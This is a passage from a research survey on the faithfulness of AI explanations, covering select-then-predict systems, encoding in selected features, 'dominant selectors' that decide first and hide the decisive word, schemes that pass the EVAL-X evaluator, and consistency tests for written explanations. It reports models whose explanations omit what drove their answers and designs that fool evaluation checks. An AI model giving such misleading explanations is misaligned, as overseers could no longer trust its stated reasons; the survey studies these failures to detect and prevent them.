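Jethani and colleagues also ran three tests on artificial data in which an eleventh variable decides which of the others matter. REAL-X selected this variable every time, while INVASE selected it in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%. In theory, INVASE and L2X should never select it, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where they did to incomplete training in INVASE and a generous feature limit in L2X. However, REAL-X picked more irrelevant variables than INVASE. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the omission. In one of the tests, INVASE scored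 71.3% and REAL-X 70.1%.

The last experiment used chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with the evaluator, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, so their selections contained little usable evidence. Two radiologists then viewed the selections for 50 X-rays in random order and ranked the four systems by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists almost always preferred REAL-X, but two people are a small panel, and their ranking measures only plausibility.

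### Encoded explanations that pass EVAL-X

The evaluator cannot learn a selector's code, but someone can design a selector around what the evaluator already knows. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this with film reviews:

1. Let an ordinary classifier read the whole review and predict its label.
2. Use word counts from the training data to find the words in the review that are most typical of that label.
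3. Present the top few words as the explanation.

Hsia and colleagues count this as encoding because the explanation uses nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. They say EVAL-X detects encoding when accuracy drops by more than 10%. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. With one word per review, the evaluator reached only 61.5%, so EVAL-X detected the scheme. With ten words it reached 83.7%, and with 100 words 92.4%, so EVAL-X did not detect the scheme in either case.

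Their other, more direct scheme uses access to the evaluator to search a review for a single word that makes it output the desired label. When they didn't have access, they trained their own copies of the evaluator and had the copies vote. Explanations of 50 words or more then also passed.

How damaging this is depends on what EVAL-X is for. It tests whether the selected words are evidence for the label, not whether the classifier relied on them. A word like "terrible" does predict a negative review, so the evaluator is right to respond to it. A good score is therefore strong evidence against a code like the single pixel, but a selector could still determine the answer first and then pick words to match.

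Picking only matching words can also make an answer look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a discharge note that says "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of returning to hospital might be 55% based on the full note, but appear to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies".

### A formal definition of encoding

These cases differ enough that it helps to have one definition for all of them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide one by separating the values in an explanation from the fact that the selector chose to show them. Let v be a set of features and x_v their values. Let E_v be 1 if the selector picks exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label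 y still depends on E_v once the values x_v are known. If it is not encoding, then

q(y | the selector shows v with values a) = q(y | x_v = a).

In other words, a reader who knows nothing about how the selector behaves can learn as much from the explanation as one who knows its behavior perfectly. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get".

One of their examples uses three random bits, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label copies a with probability 90%. When c is 0, it copies b with probability 90%. Suppose the selector shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. A reader who sees a = 1 and doesn't know this rule should put the chance that the label is 1 at 70%, the average of 90% (if c is 1) and 50% (if c is 0). A reader who knows the rule will say 90%, because seeing a reveals that c is 1. The selector is therefore encoding, even though a is itself evidence about the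 label.

EVAL-X can give this selector a higher score than one that doesn't encode. The score is the average log-probability of the correct label, so closer to zero is better. The encoding selector gets −0.44, while a selector that always shows *a* gets −0.61. To beat the encoding selector without encoding, an explanation has to show *c* along with the relevant bit, which gives −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can never reach the best possible EVAL-X score. But when a limit on length makes that score unattainable, an encoding explanation may score highest.

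They propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts α times the information that E_v gives about the label once the values are known. With α = 20, as in their experiments, the score of the encoding selector above drops to about −2.5. If α is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In practice, other trained networks have to estimate the penalty, and a large α also magnifies their errors, so STRIPE-X can wrongly reject a good explanation.

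REAL-X itself fails this test when it can select only a small part of the input. Puli and colleagues composed images from four patches, two of plain colour and two of animals. One of the colour patches determined which animal patch set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. Its perfect record on control-flow features in the earlier tests therefore depended on being allowed to select enough features.

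Language models can do the same without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open model from 2024, to judge short film reviews and list every word it based its judgement on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, which determined which adjective applied.

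### Preventing the code

Another approach restricts what the selection can depend on. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proves that a selection carries no extra information if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. This would repair a weakness in the guarantee for text excerpts, where editing an unselected word can change which words the selector picks. Under the new condition, changing the unselected features does not change the probability of that selection.

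Existing methods break this condition. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a small problem with ten binary features. For each number of selected features, they calculated the best accuracy possible without encoding. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label's formula makes that impossible for a predictor that uses only two.

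Their own method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. It uses only the values already revealed to choose each feature and to decide when to stop, and it can't take a feature back. It therefore has to make the first choice without seeing any feature values. If every combination of feature values can occur, a selector limited to one feature cannot adapt its choice to the input. This matters less with more steps. On images of clothing, SUWR did better with six small patches than a selector that shows the same ten patches for every image.

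Researchers can also leave the selector free and train the predictor to resist codes. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe photographs of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. A selector could signal the class by showing sea for boats and sky for islands. They add a hostile selector, which can exploit this code by showing the sky from a boat photograph. The predictor's input doesn't show which selector chose it, so the predictor learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, and the helpful selector has to find a feature that distinguishes boats from islands. The predictor's results with both selectors on test data give a lower bound on how informative the helpful selector's features are.

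The bound weakens when features cluster differently in the two classes. In one example, the first class contains six pictures that each show a different fruit and one picture of six fish, while the second contains six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture of all six fruits. Each individual fruit or fish appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help a reader identify the class. Yet a code in which any fruit means the first class and any fish means the second works for twelve of the fourteen pictures, and the hostile selector can exploit only the other two.

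The attacker that Liu and colleagues train on beer and hotel reviews follows similar logic. They also explain how a code can arise in data that has no misleading patterns. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so they don't help predict the label. But the predictor receives only the full stops that the selector sends. If the selector happens to send them slightly more often from positive reviews, a full stop in an excerpt becomes a sign of a positive review. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for sending still more of them from those reviews. Cleaning the data beforehand cannot prevent the problem, because the selector creates the correlation during training.

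On beer reviews, teaching the predictor to treat the attacker's excerpts as uninformative reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%, close to random guessing. However, the attacker could pick a genuine compliment from a mostly negative review, and the predictor could learn to ignore compliments. Liu and colleagues prove that this does limited harm in an idealised setting. If compliments are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor still gives a compliment at least a 75% probability of being positive.

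## Sentiment classifiers whose selector has already decided

A selector can control the answer without a code by working out a label from the full text and then passing on ordinary, relevant words that lead the predictor to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector and illustrate it with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The reviewer liked the film, but the system answers "negative" and highlights "disappointed".

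In this example, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also turns up in phrases like "not disappointed". The system reaches its answer in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review and, because of "Iran", classifies it as negative.
2. It passes on "disappointed", which it sends only from reviews it has classified as negative.
3. The predictor reads "disappointed" and answers "negative".

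The coupling guarantee holds. If someone changes "Iran" to "Hawaii" and keeps the excerpt fixed, the predictor receives the same word and gives the same answer. But if the selector reads the changed review, it classifies the review as positive and picks a different excerpt, and the answer becomes "positive". The original explanation omits the country name, which decided the answer. The reader sees only a word that expresses disappointment and a label that fits it, and will probably conclude that the system made too much of a mild complaint.

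An example with invented numbers shows why the predictor learns to follow the selector's decision. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative, so the word alone makes a negative review 60% likely. The selector classifies 580 of the reviews as negative, 540 correctly and 40 wrongly, and sends "disappointed" only from those 580. When the predictor receives "disappointed", the review is therefore negative 93% of the time (540 out of 580). The increase from 60% to 93% comes from the rest of the review, so this is encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense, even though the word is real evidence. They give a similar example, in which a reviewer had a "terrible" day and found the film "not great". The selector bases its decision on "not great" but sends "terrible", because that word is the clearer sign of a bad review.

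The general problem is that nothing explains why the selector chose the words it did, which matters when someone wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two systems that both label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only "nice", while the other highlights something closer to a summary. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, nobody can check this from the word "nice", because the selector may have weighed the sturdiness before choosing that word.

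### Training selectors to imitate human highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg assume that the selector in the Iran example learned from highlights made by people. Such training is still in use. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a selector that learns to predict, for each word of a text, whether human annotators marked it as evidence of a moral concern. (The classifier there also reads the rest of the text, so the coupling guarantee does not apply.)

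A selector that learns from both the task and the highlights has, roughly, this cost:

prediction error + μ × mismatch with the human highlights

Here μ is a weight that the developer sets. Few annotators would mark "Iran" as a reason to call a review negative, even if the word is statistically useful. With the usual measure of mismatch, giving an unmarked word a 90% chance of selection adds a penalty of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3, while a 10% chance adds about 0.1, so the second term pushes "Iran" out of the excerpt. But the first term still rewards the selector for using "Iran" to work out the label, and the second term doesn't penalize this. Without the human highlights, the selector could have included "Iran" in the excerpt, where a reader would have seen the problem.

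Training the selector on the highlights can also teach it to classify. Annotators usually mark words that support a label they already know, so they would mark "disappointed" in a negative review and "interesting" in a positive one. To reproduce their highlights on a mixed review, the selector has to predict the label first.

Plausibility is therefore a poor remedy for misleading excerpts. Requiring it would rule out an excerpt of just a full stop, but not "disappointed", which would match a human highlight perfectly. Liu and colleagues showed that high accuracy can go with meaningless excerpts, but they judge excerpts mainly by their overlap with human highlights, which would not detect a dominant selector. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People sometimes explain a decision to persuade, but the person receiving an AI system's explanation wants to understand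 the decision. When the decision is wrong, a plausible excerpt can make a prejudice look like an innocent mistake.

The Iran example is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that generated explanations favour respectable reasons. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) examines language models that predict whether customers will use coupons and vouchers. When the models wrote a rationale first, they played down the strongest predictor, how often the customer had previously used vouchers, in favour of activity data with almost no predictive value. The rank correlation for that predictor fell from 0.52 to 0.19. Here the weaker reasons seem to have affected the predictions too, whereas a dominant selector keeps using the strong predictor and leaves it out of the explanation.

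### A hidden classifier

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show that any opaque classifier can be turned into a select-then-predict system:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. If it answers "positive", select the first word of the text. If it answers "negative", select the first two.
3. Train a second classifier to recover the label from the selected words.

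The result is as accurate as the original classifier and just as opaque. The trick is obvious to anyone who looks at the excerpts, so Zheng and colleagues disguise it. They change the second step to select the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's answer. They also suggest training a single network to imitate the first two steps. That network would look like any other selector from the outside, and ordinary training could produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

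They conclude that people need to understand the selector before they can treat its excerpt as an explanation. Otherwise, accepting the excerpt is no different from accepting an opaque classifier's answer. They compare the excerpt to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its answer. That list also determines the answer, but researchers rarely call it an explanation, because an opaque network produced it. The comparison is a little harsh, since people can read an excerpt and check whether its words support the answer. But it holds for the step from the full text to the excerpt, which is also opaque.

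### Small changes in wording

To see how well people can understand real selectors, Zheng and colleagues trained two of the earlier designs on single-sentence film reviews with five possible ratings. Bastings and colleagues' design selected 24.9% of the words and predicted the right rating 47.3% of the time. Lei and colleagues' design selected 23.1% and was right 43.3% of the time. Both were small networks with about 7.3 million parameters.

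They then replaced one word in each sentence with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". A language model proposed replacements that fitted the sentence, and a dictionary database filtered out those with a different meaning. Five graduate students checked 100 of the changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. In all 91, the students thought the original excerpt still supported the answer.

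Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements that left the system's answer unchanged. Even so, the selection changed in 33.5% of cases for the first system and 22.6% for the second. For the first system, about 70% of the changes affected a word other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. In one sentence, replacing "great" with "big" in the phrase "great leaps of faith" changed which surrounding words the system selected.

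These figures may exaggerate the first system's instability, because Zheng and colleagues counted any word with a score above zero as selected. Instability also doesn't prove that the selector had already decided, since a selector that only summarised could be unstable too.

They also tested whether people could learn to predict a selector's choices. Graduate students with experience in machine learning studied ten examples of how the selection changed with the wording. They then each answered 20 questions, picking the real before-and-after selection from two options. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, so they had learned little or nothing from the examples. But the task was difficult, and someone might fail it and still know roughly what kinds of words a selector tends to select.

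### Checking a claim that the predictor cannot see

*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) provides more direct evidence that selectors make the decision. Holvoet used a fact-checking task in which the input is a claim and a Wikipedia passage, and the system must say whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. This is impossible without knowing the claim, so Holvoet added a penalty for every word of the claim that the selector picked and measured whether the system could still answer.

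The table gives the best run of each type, with excerpts of 10% of the input. The outside predictor was trained separately on full inputs. Accuracy is in per cent, on validation data.

| System | Share of claim selected | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads everything | – | 93 | – |
| Model that reads only the passage | – | 53 | – |
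| Selector and predictor | 90% | 87 | 84 |
| The same, with a penalty for selecting the claim | 0% | 82 | 49 |
| The same, with a penalty for disagreeing with the outside predictor | 80% | 85 | 73 |

The predictor was still right 82% of the time without seeing the claim. Only the selector received the claim, so it must have either compared the claim with the passage and passed on the result, or passed on enough about the claim for the predictor to infer the result. Human highlights could affect "Iran" in the same way, because they also make the selector less likely to show certain words but don't stop it from using them.

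Holvoet could not find out how the excerpts conveyed the answer. One consisted of little more than "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", repeated several times, yet the system correctly answered that the passage supported the claim. Some excerpts may have given away the claim. For the claim that Harris Jayaraj is Indian, the selector picked "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu", and a person could almost reconstruct the claim from those words. The outside predictor's 49% may also be too low, because that model had learned from complete texts and may have handled fragments badly. Neither point explains how a system whose predictor never saw the claim could do so much better than a model that read the whole passage.

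The penalty was not always necessary. Holvoet trained the ordinary system seven times for each excerpt length, changing only the random starting point, and the system selected anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim. Some runs that selected only 2% to 4% still reached 75% to 77% on test data, compared with 56% for the model that read only the passage. A developer who trained the system once could have ended up with a selector that took almost all of the claim or almost none of it.

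For the last row of the table, Holvoet trained the system to give the same answers as the outside predictor would from the same excerpt. Across all runs with 10% excerpts, this reduced the average gap in accuracy between the two predictors from 21 percentage points to 8. It is a good defence against private codes, but it would not fix the Iran example, because an outside predictor would also read "disappointed" as negative and the two would agree.

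### Explaining the explainer

Adding another network to explain the selector does not solve the problem. If the new network picks the few words that the selector can read, the selector can react to "Iran" only if "Iran" is among them. But the new network reads the whole review and may react to "Iran" itself. Putting yet another network in front of it leads to the same problem, because some stage has to read the full input, and the coupling guarantee never covers how that stage chooses what to pass on.

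One way to constrain an explainer is to test how useful its explanations are. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a language model that writes short texts about another model's internal activations and learns to make them useful for reconstructing those activations. Experimenters first taught it to add a phrase about destroying Carthage to every explanation. Training for reconstruction then removed the phrase in fewer than 100 steps, apparently because it used some of the 150 available tokens without helping the reconstruction. This kind of training removes useless claims, but it would not necessarily remove a misleading phrase that helped with the reconstruction.

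The regress can stop at a selector that has no information about the task. A selector that was never trained to judge sentiment is less likely to determine the sentiment before choosing words. The selector in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, which looks for evidence about named variables, comes close, though it learned from labels that other models produced. The extreme case is a selector that always shows the same part of the input, such as the first sentence. Puli and colleagues point out that a constant selection cannot encode anything, though it will often miss what matters. It is harder to withhold the task from a large language model, which can judge sentiment without special training and may infer the excerpt's purpose.

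Another place to stop is a selector simple enough for people to read. A program that selects every word on a published list of opinion words can be checked by hand, and it would never choose "disappointed" because of "Iran". But the whole selector has to be simple. In Zheng and colleagues' disguised system, the rule "select the three most negative words" is simple, but a hidden classifier decides whether to apply it. Holvoet suggests using a selector too weak to do the task itself. That might work for fact-checking, but even quite small networks can judge the sentiment of a review.

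Finally, people can test an explanation without knowing where it came from. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that changes one detail of the input, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions that detail. In the paper's example, somebody stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the test adds the word "secretly". For the film review, a tester could change "Hawaii" to "Iran". The answer would switch to "negative" while the highlight showed only "disappointed", so the explanation would fail.

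The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which asks an observer to predict the system's answers, could also expose the problem. Someone shown the explanation "disappointed" would expect the review to stay negative when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", and would be wrong. But the test has to include that change. If it altered only the complaint about the film's length, the explanation might seem quite helpful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn that measuring how well people can predict a model will not necessarily detect a dominant selector. Such tests can avoid the regress, but only for the changes that someone thinks to try.

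### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution is to let the system decide openly before it selects anything. They call it predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text x and gives an answer, ŷ = m(x).
2. The selector chooses a highlight h to support that answer.
3. The same predictor reads only the highlighted words, and the highlight is accepted only if m(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

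This design guarantees that the system chose the highlight after deciding, that the highlighted words support the decision, and that they are enough for the predictor to reach the same answer. Because the decision has already been made, the selector cannot influence it. Accuracy does not drop either, because the answer comes from the full text.

This approach loses the guarantee that the predictor did not use the unselected text. In the film review, the predictor reads "Iran" directly and may answer "negative" because of it. The system can still highlight "disappointed" if that word alone also produces "negative". The highlight now presents "disappointed" as evidence for the answer, without suggesting that nothing else mattered. Someone who wanted to understand the decision loses less than it seems, because the old guarantee never stopped "Iran" from affecting the answer through the selector.

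Passing the third step is not very demanding, because many different highlights may produce the same answer. The word "nice" from the book-holder review would probably pass and would still tell a reader very little. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest highlights that explain why the system gave one answer and not another:

1. The user names the answer they expected and highlights words that they think support it.
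2. The predictor reads only those words. If it does not give the expected answer, the user has learned that it does not treat them as sufficient evidence.
3. If it does give the expected answer, the system searches for the smallest addition that brings back its original answer.

They tried an automatic version on a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones, which their model had misfiled under science and technology instead of business. The model correctly answered "business" when given the story without its headline. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the wrong answer. If a similar search on the film review listed every word that by itself turned "positive" into "negative", it could reveal "Iran" as well as "disappointed".

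Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the predictor on sentences with missing words. If the predictor has learned only from complete sentences, its answers to these fragments may be arbitrary. They also think that selection should come before prediction and that people should be able to understand the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated the first problem by using BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, and by including randomly highlighted texts when they trained it for the task. Madsen and colleagues describe later work that also trains general-purpose language models on partial inputs, so that inputs with missing words resemble their training data. This makes the third step more meaningful, though the training has to work for the kinds of highlights that the selector produces.

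A highlight can also be sufficient without being what the answer depended on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the two properties as separate criteria that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose "Iran" and "disappointed" would each produce "negative" alone. Each word is sufficient, but removing either one changes nothing because the other still produces the same answer. A reviewer who removed only one word at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so the reviewer would need to remove both together.

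*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies a closely related approach to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A model first predicts whether the court found a violation, and one of the extraction methods then looks for a short excerpt that could replace the full text and give similar results. Legal experts disagreed with what the methods extracted. Their disagreement concerns plausibility, so the methods may have picked the wrong passages, or they may have correctly shown that the model relied on passages no lawyer would.

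## Written explanations that a second model turns into a label

An excerpt can only repeat words from the input, and in some tasks the input doesn't contain the reason for the answer. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise might be that two doctors are operating on a patient, and the hypothesis that they are operating on a man. The pair is neutral because the patient may be a woman, but neither sentence contains this reason. A coupled system for this task needs an explainer that writes its own sentence, such as "Not every patient is a man", and an answerer that picks a label based only on that sentence.

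### The e-SNLI explanations

To train such explainers, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018, *e-SNLI*) paid crowd workers to explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard labeled dataset. Each worker saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the important words, and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. The instructions asked for explanations that make sense without the pair. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, 9.62% were wrong or uninformative. The rate was almost 20% for entailment pairs, where workers often gave only part of the argument.

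Camburu and colleagues then trained one network to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to pick a label from the explanation alone. The second network picked the right label for 96.83% of test pairs when it was given the human explanations. The best pipeline of the two networks, which used the first network's explanations, was right for 81.71%. A joint model that predicted the label and then explained it was right for 83.96%.

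The pipeline's explanations were better, though. Among correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100, 64% of its explanations were correct, against 35% for the joint model. Part of this difference came from the pipeline's more advanced network, since a simpler pipeline scored 50%. Camburu and colleagues took the result as a reason to be more confident that a pipeline's correct labels rest on the right reasons.

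### How wording gives the label away

The workers knew the label when they wrote, and they often used "X implies Y" for entailment, "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "cannot X and Y at the same time" for contradictions. An answerer can learn to predict the label from these phrases and ignore what X and Y are.

An explanation from one of the e-SNLI pipelines shows the problem. The premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. The explainer wrote that a person cannot look "at a medical and a book at the same time", and the answerer correctly picked "contradiction". The explanation is nonsense and mentions neither the man nor the sandwich, but its phrasing is typical of contradictions and would be just as typical with any other two nouns.

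The answerer cannot detect this because it never receives the pair. Replacing the explanation with one written about a different contradiction would usually not change the label.

A sensible explanation can have the opposite fault and fail to determine the label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A second model that reads only this explanation has to guess the label, so training favours explanations whose wording determines it.

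Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that an explainer has to infer the label before it can explain it. The explanation is in fluent English, but its form still encodes the label for the answerer, and the system resembles one that answers first and explains afterwards.

### One explanation for every label

NILE is Kumar and Talukdar's attempt to prevent this. It works in three steps:

1. Train three copies of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, each on human explanations for one label.
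2. For every sentence pair, have each copy write an explanation for its own label, whether or not that label is right.
3. Let a classifier score the three labels and pick the highest.

For the premise "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" and the hypothesis that a few people are catching fish, the entailment copy generated "catching fish is a form of competition", the neutral copy generated "Competing in a race does not imply catching fish", and the contradiction copy generated "competing and catching are different actions". Every pair comes with all three kinds of phrasing, so the words "does not imply" no longer reveal the label. A classifier that sees only the explanations must judge which explanation is most credible. The entailment explanation is easy to reject, but choosing between the other two is harder. The neutral explanation is true, and the contradiction explanation is weak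 because people can often do two different things at once.

Only one NILE variant, NILE-PH, restricts its classifier to the explanations. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best version of each variant. MNLI is a more varied collection of sentence pairs that none of the systems had trained on.

| System | What the classifier reads | Coupling guarantee | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
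| Ordinary classifier, explained afterwards | The sentence pair | No | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| e-SNLI pipeline, rebuilt with newer networks | One explanation | Yes | 86.2 | 56.1 |
| NILE-PH | Three explanations | Yes | 88.1 | 61.3 |
| NILE-NS | The pair and the explanations | No | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| NILE | The pair and the explanations | No | 90.9 | 72.9 |

NILE-PH scores 3.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary classifier on SNLI and 18 points lower on MNLI, so making the label depend on the explanations hurts performance much more on unfamiliar text. Its guarantee also covers the three explanations together. If a screen shows only the winning explanation, the two hidden ones can still influence the label.

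### Tests that separate wording from content

Kumar and Talukdar tested the variants that also read the sentence pair by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label. The phrasing was still typical of that label, but the content no longer fitted the pair. NILE-NS's accuracy fell only slightly, from about 92% to between 88% and 90%. It had presumably used the phrasing to tell which label it was scoring and judged the pair directly. NILE's accuracy fell to between 32% and 35%, about chance, because its training had included mismatched explanations as negative examples.

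This test would reveal little about NILE-PH. Its classifier receives no information about the pair except the explanations, so random explanations would reduce any such system's accuracy to chance.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a more general score. They train a separate model, the simulator, to predict a system's output, as a stand-in for a human observer. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The score is calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

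gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy on that group from 80% to 100%. The other ten lower its accuracy on their group from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 17 points, but LAS is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5, because LAS weights the two groups equally.

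Hase and colleagues applied the score to SNLI and to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. All their systems let the answering model read the input, so none has the coupling guarantee. Simulator accuracy below is in per cent, and LAS is in percentage points.

| Source of the explanation | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
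| Humans | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Separate explainer, from the input alone | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per label | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |
| Joint model, from the input alone | 93.7 | −15.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 |
| Joint model, for its predicted label | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |

With the explanations in the last row, the simulator predicted the joint model almost perfectly on SNLI and did better on CommonsenseQA than with human explanations. The benefit on CommonsenseQA disappears after controlling for leakage. Crowd workers did not adjust for leakage, and the best predictor of how highly they rated an explanation was whether it leaked the answer.

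The scores are rough. About 97% of human e-SNLI explanations leak, so the remaining 3% determine half of the human score. With a different simulator, the human score dropped from 4.3 to −1.1. Retraining with other random seeds raised the worst score in the table from −15.8 to about −5. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 examples, their scores for individual examples correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29).

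LAS can also fail on coupled systems. If the answerer computes the label from the explanation alone, a good enough simulator can do the same. Every explanation then counts as leaking, which leaves the non-leaking group empty and the score undefined. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *RORA* when they added the answer to every explanation in a set of yes-or-no questions. They also found that LAS gave a score of 0.131 to empty restatements of the question and answer, but only 0.024 to human-written facts that supported the answer.

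Their alternative uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and trains an evaluator to ignore them. This method scored the human facts at 0.115 and the restatements at 0.043. Adding the answer to the facts raised their score only slightly, to 0.119.

### Contradictory explanations from one system

A reader might take "Snowboarding is done outside" as a general rule that the system applies. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, showed that this can be wrong for the coupled e-SNLI pipeline. Their search had four steps:

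1. Take an explanation that the pipeline has written, and turn it into a contradictory one by deleting "not" or switching to another label's phrasing.
2. Use a second network, trained to work backwards, to write a hypothesis that might produce the contradictory explanation.
3. Give the pipeline the original premise with this new hypothesis.
4. Check whether it writes the contradictory explanation word for word.

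One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the pipeline wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and answered "entailment". For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and answered "contradiction". The coupling guarantee holds in both cases because each label came from the explanation shown with it.

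The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. Camburu and colleagues estimated from a sample that 82% involved realistic hypotheses, which leaves about 443, or 4.5% of the test set. They also read explanations by hand, checking the first 50 and then samples about particular topics, but found no contradictions that way.

A contradiction means that at least one explanation misdescribes the decision or that the system decided badly at least once, but it doesn't show which. In the coupled pipeline, the answerer did use both sentences about snowboarding, but that doesn't explain why the explainer wrote opposite claims about the same premise.

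In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) built a faster search that also replaces words with their opposites. It succeeded on 3.1% of test pairs for NILE and 12.9% for WT5, a joint model. (Their NILE was 90.7% accurate, which matches the accuracy of a variant that also reads the pair.) People's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to consistency. On commonsense questions, people rated WT5's explanations higher than an older system's, but WT5's contradicted each other more often.

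Larger language models have similar problems. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answers that penguins cannot. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé) asked three language models to explain their verdicts on whether online reviews were genuine. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations failed to favour the model's verdict over the opposite one. These models explained their answers afterwards, so the figures do not measure systems whose answers are made to depend on their explanations, but they suggest that fluent explanations often give little support for the answers they accompany.

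### The accuracy gap

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compares pipelines with joint models, both built from the language model T5. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CoS-E is a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA.

| Data set | Answer only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
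| CoS-E, first version | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E, second version | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

The pipeline did worse than the joint model on all three, even though it used two networks instead of one. The main cause seems to be that its explainer learned only from human explanations, not from the correct answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the pipeline's answerer explanations from the joint model, its accuracy on the first version of CoS-E rose from 53.47% to 62.00%, which closed three quarters of the gap with the joint model. But the joint model writes its answer first, so its explanations may work better because they follow a decision already made.

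Explanations also leave things out. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. The answerer has to choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. Showing the answerer the question along with the human explanation raised accuracy on CoS-E from 84.84% to 90.42%. On e-SNLI, where workers had tried to write self-contained explanations, the gain was only about one percentage point.

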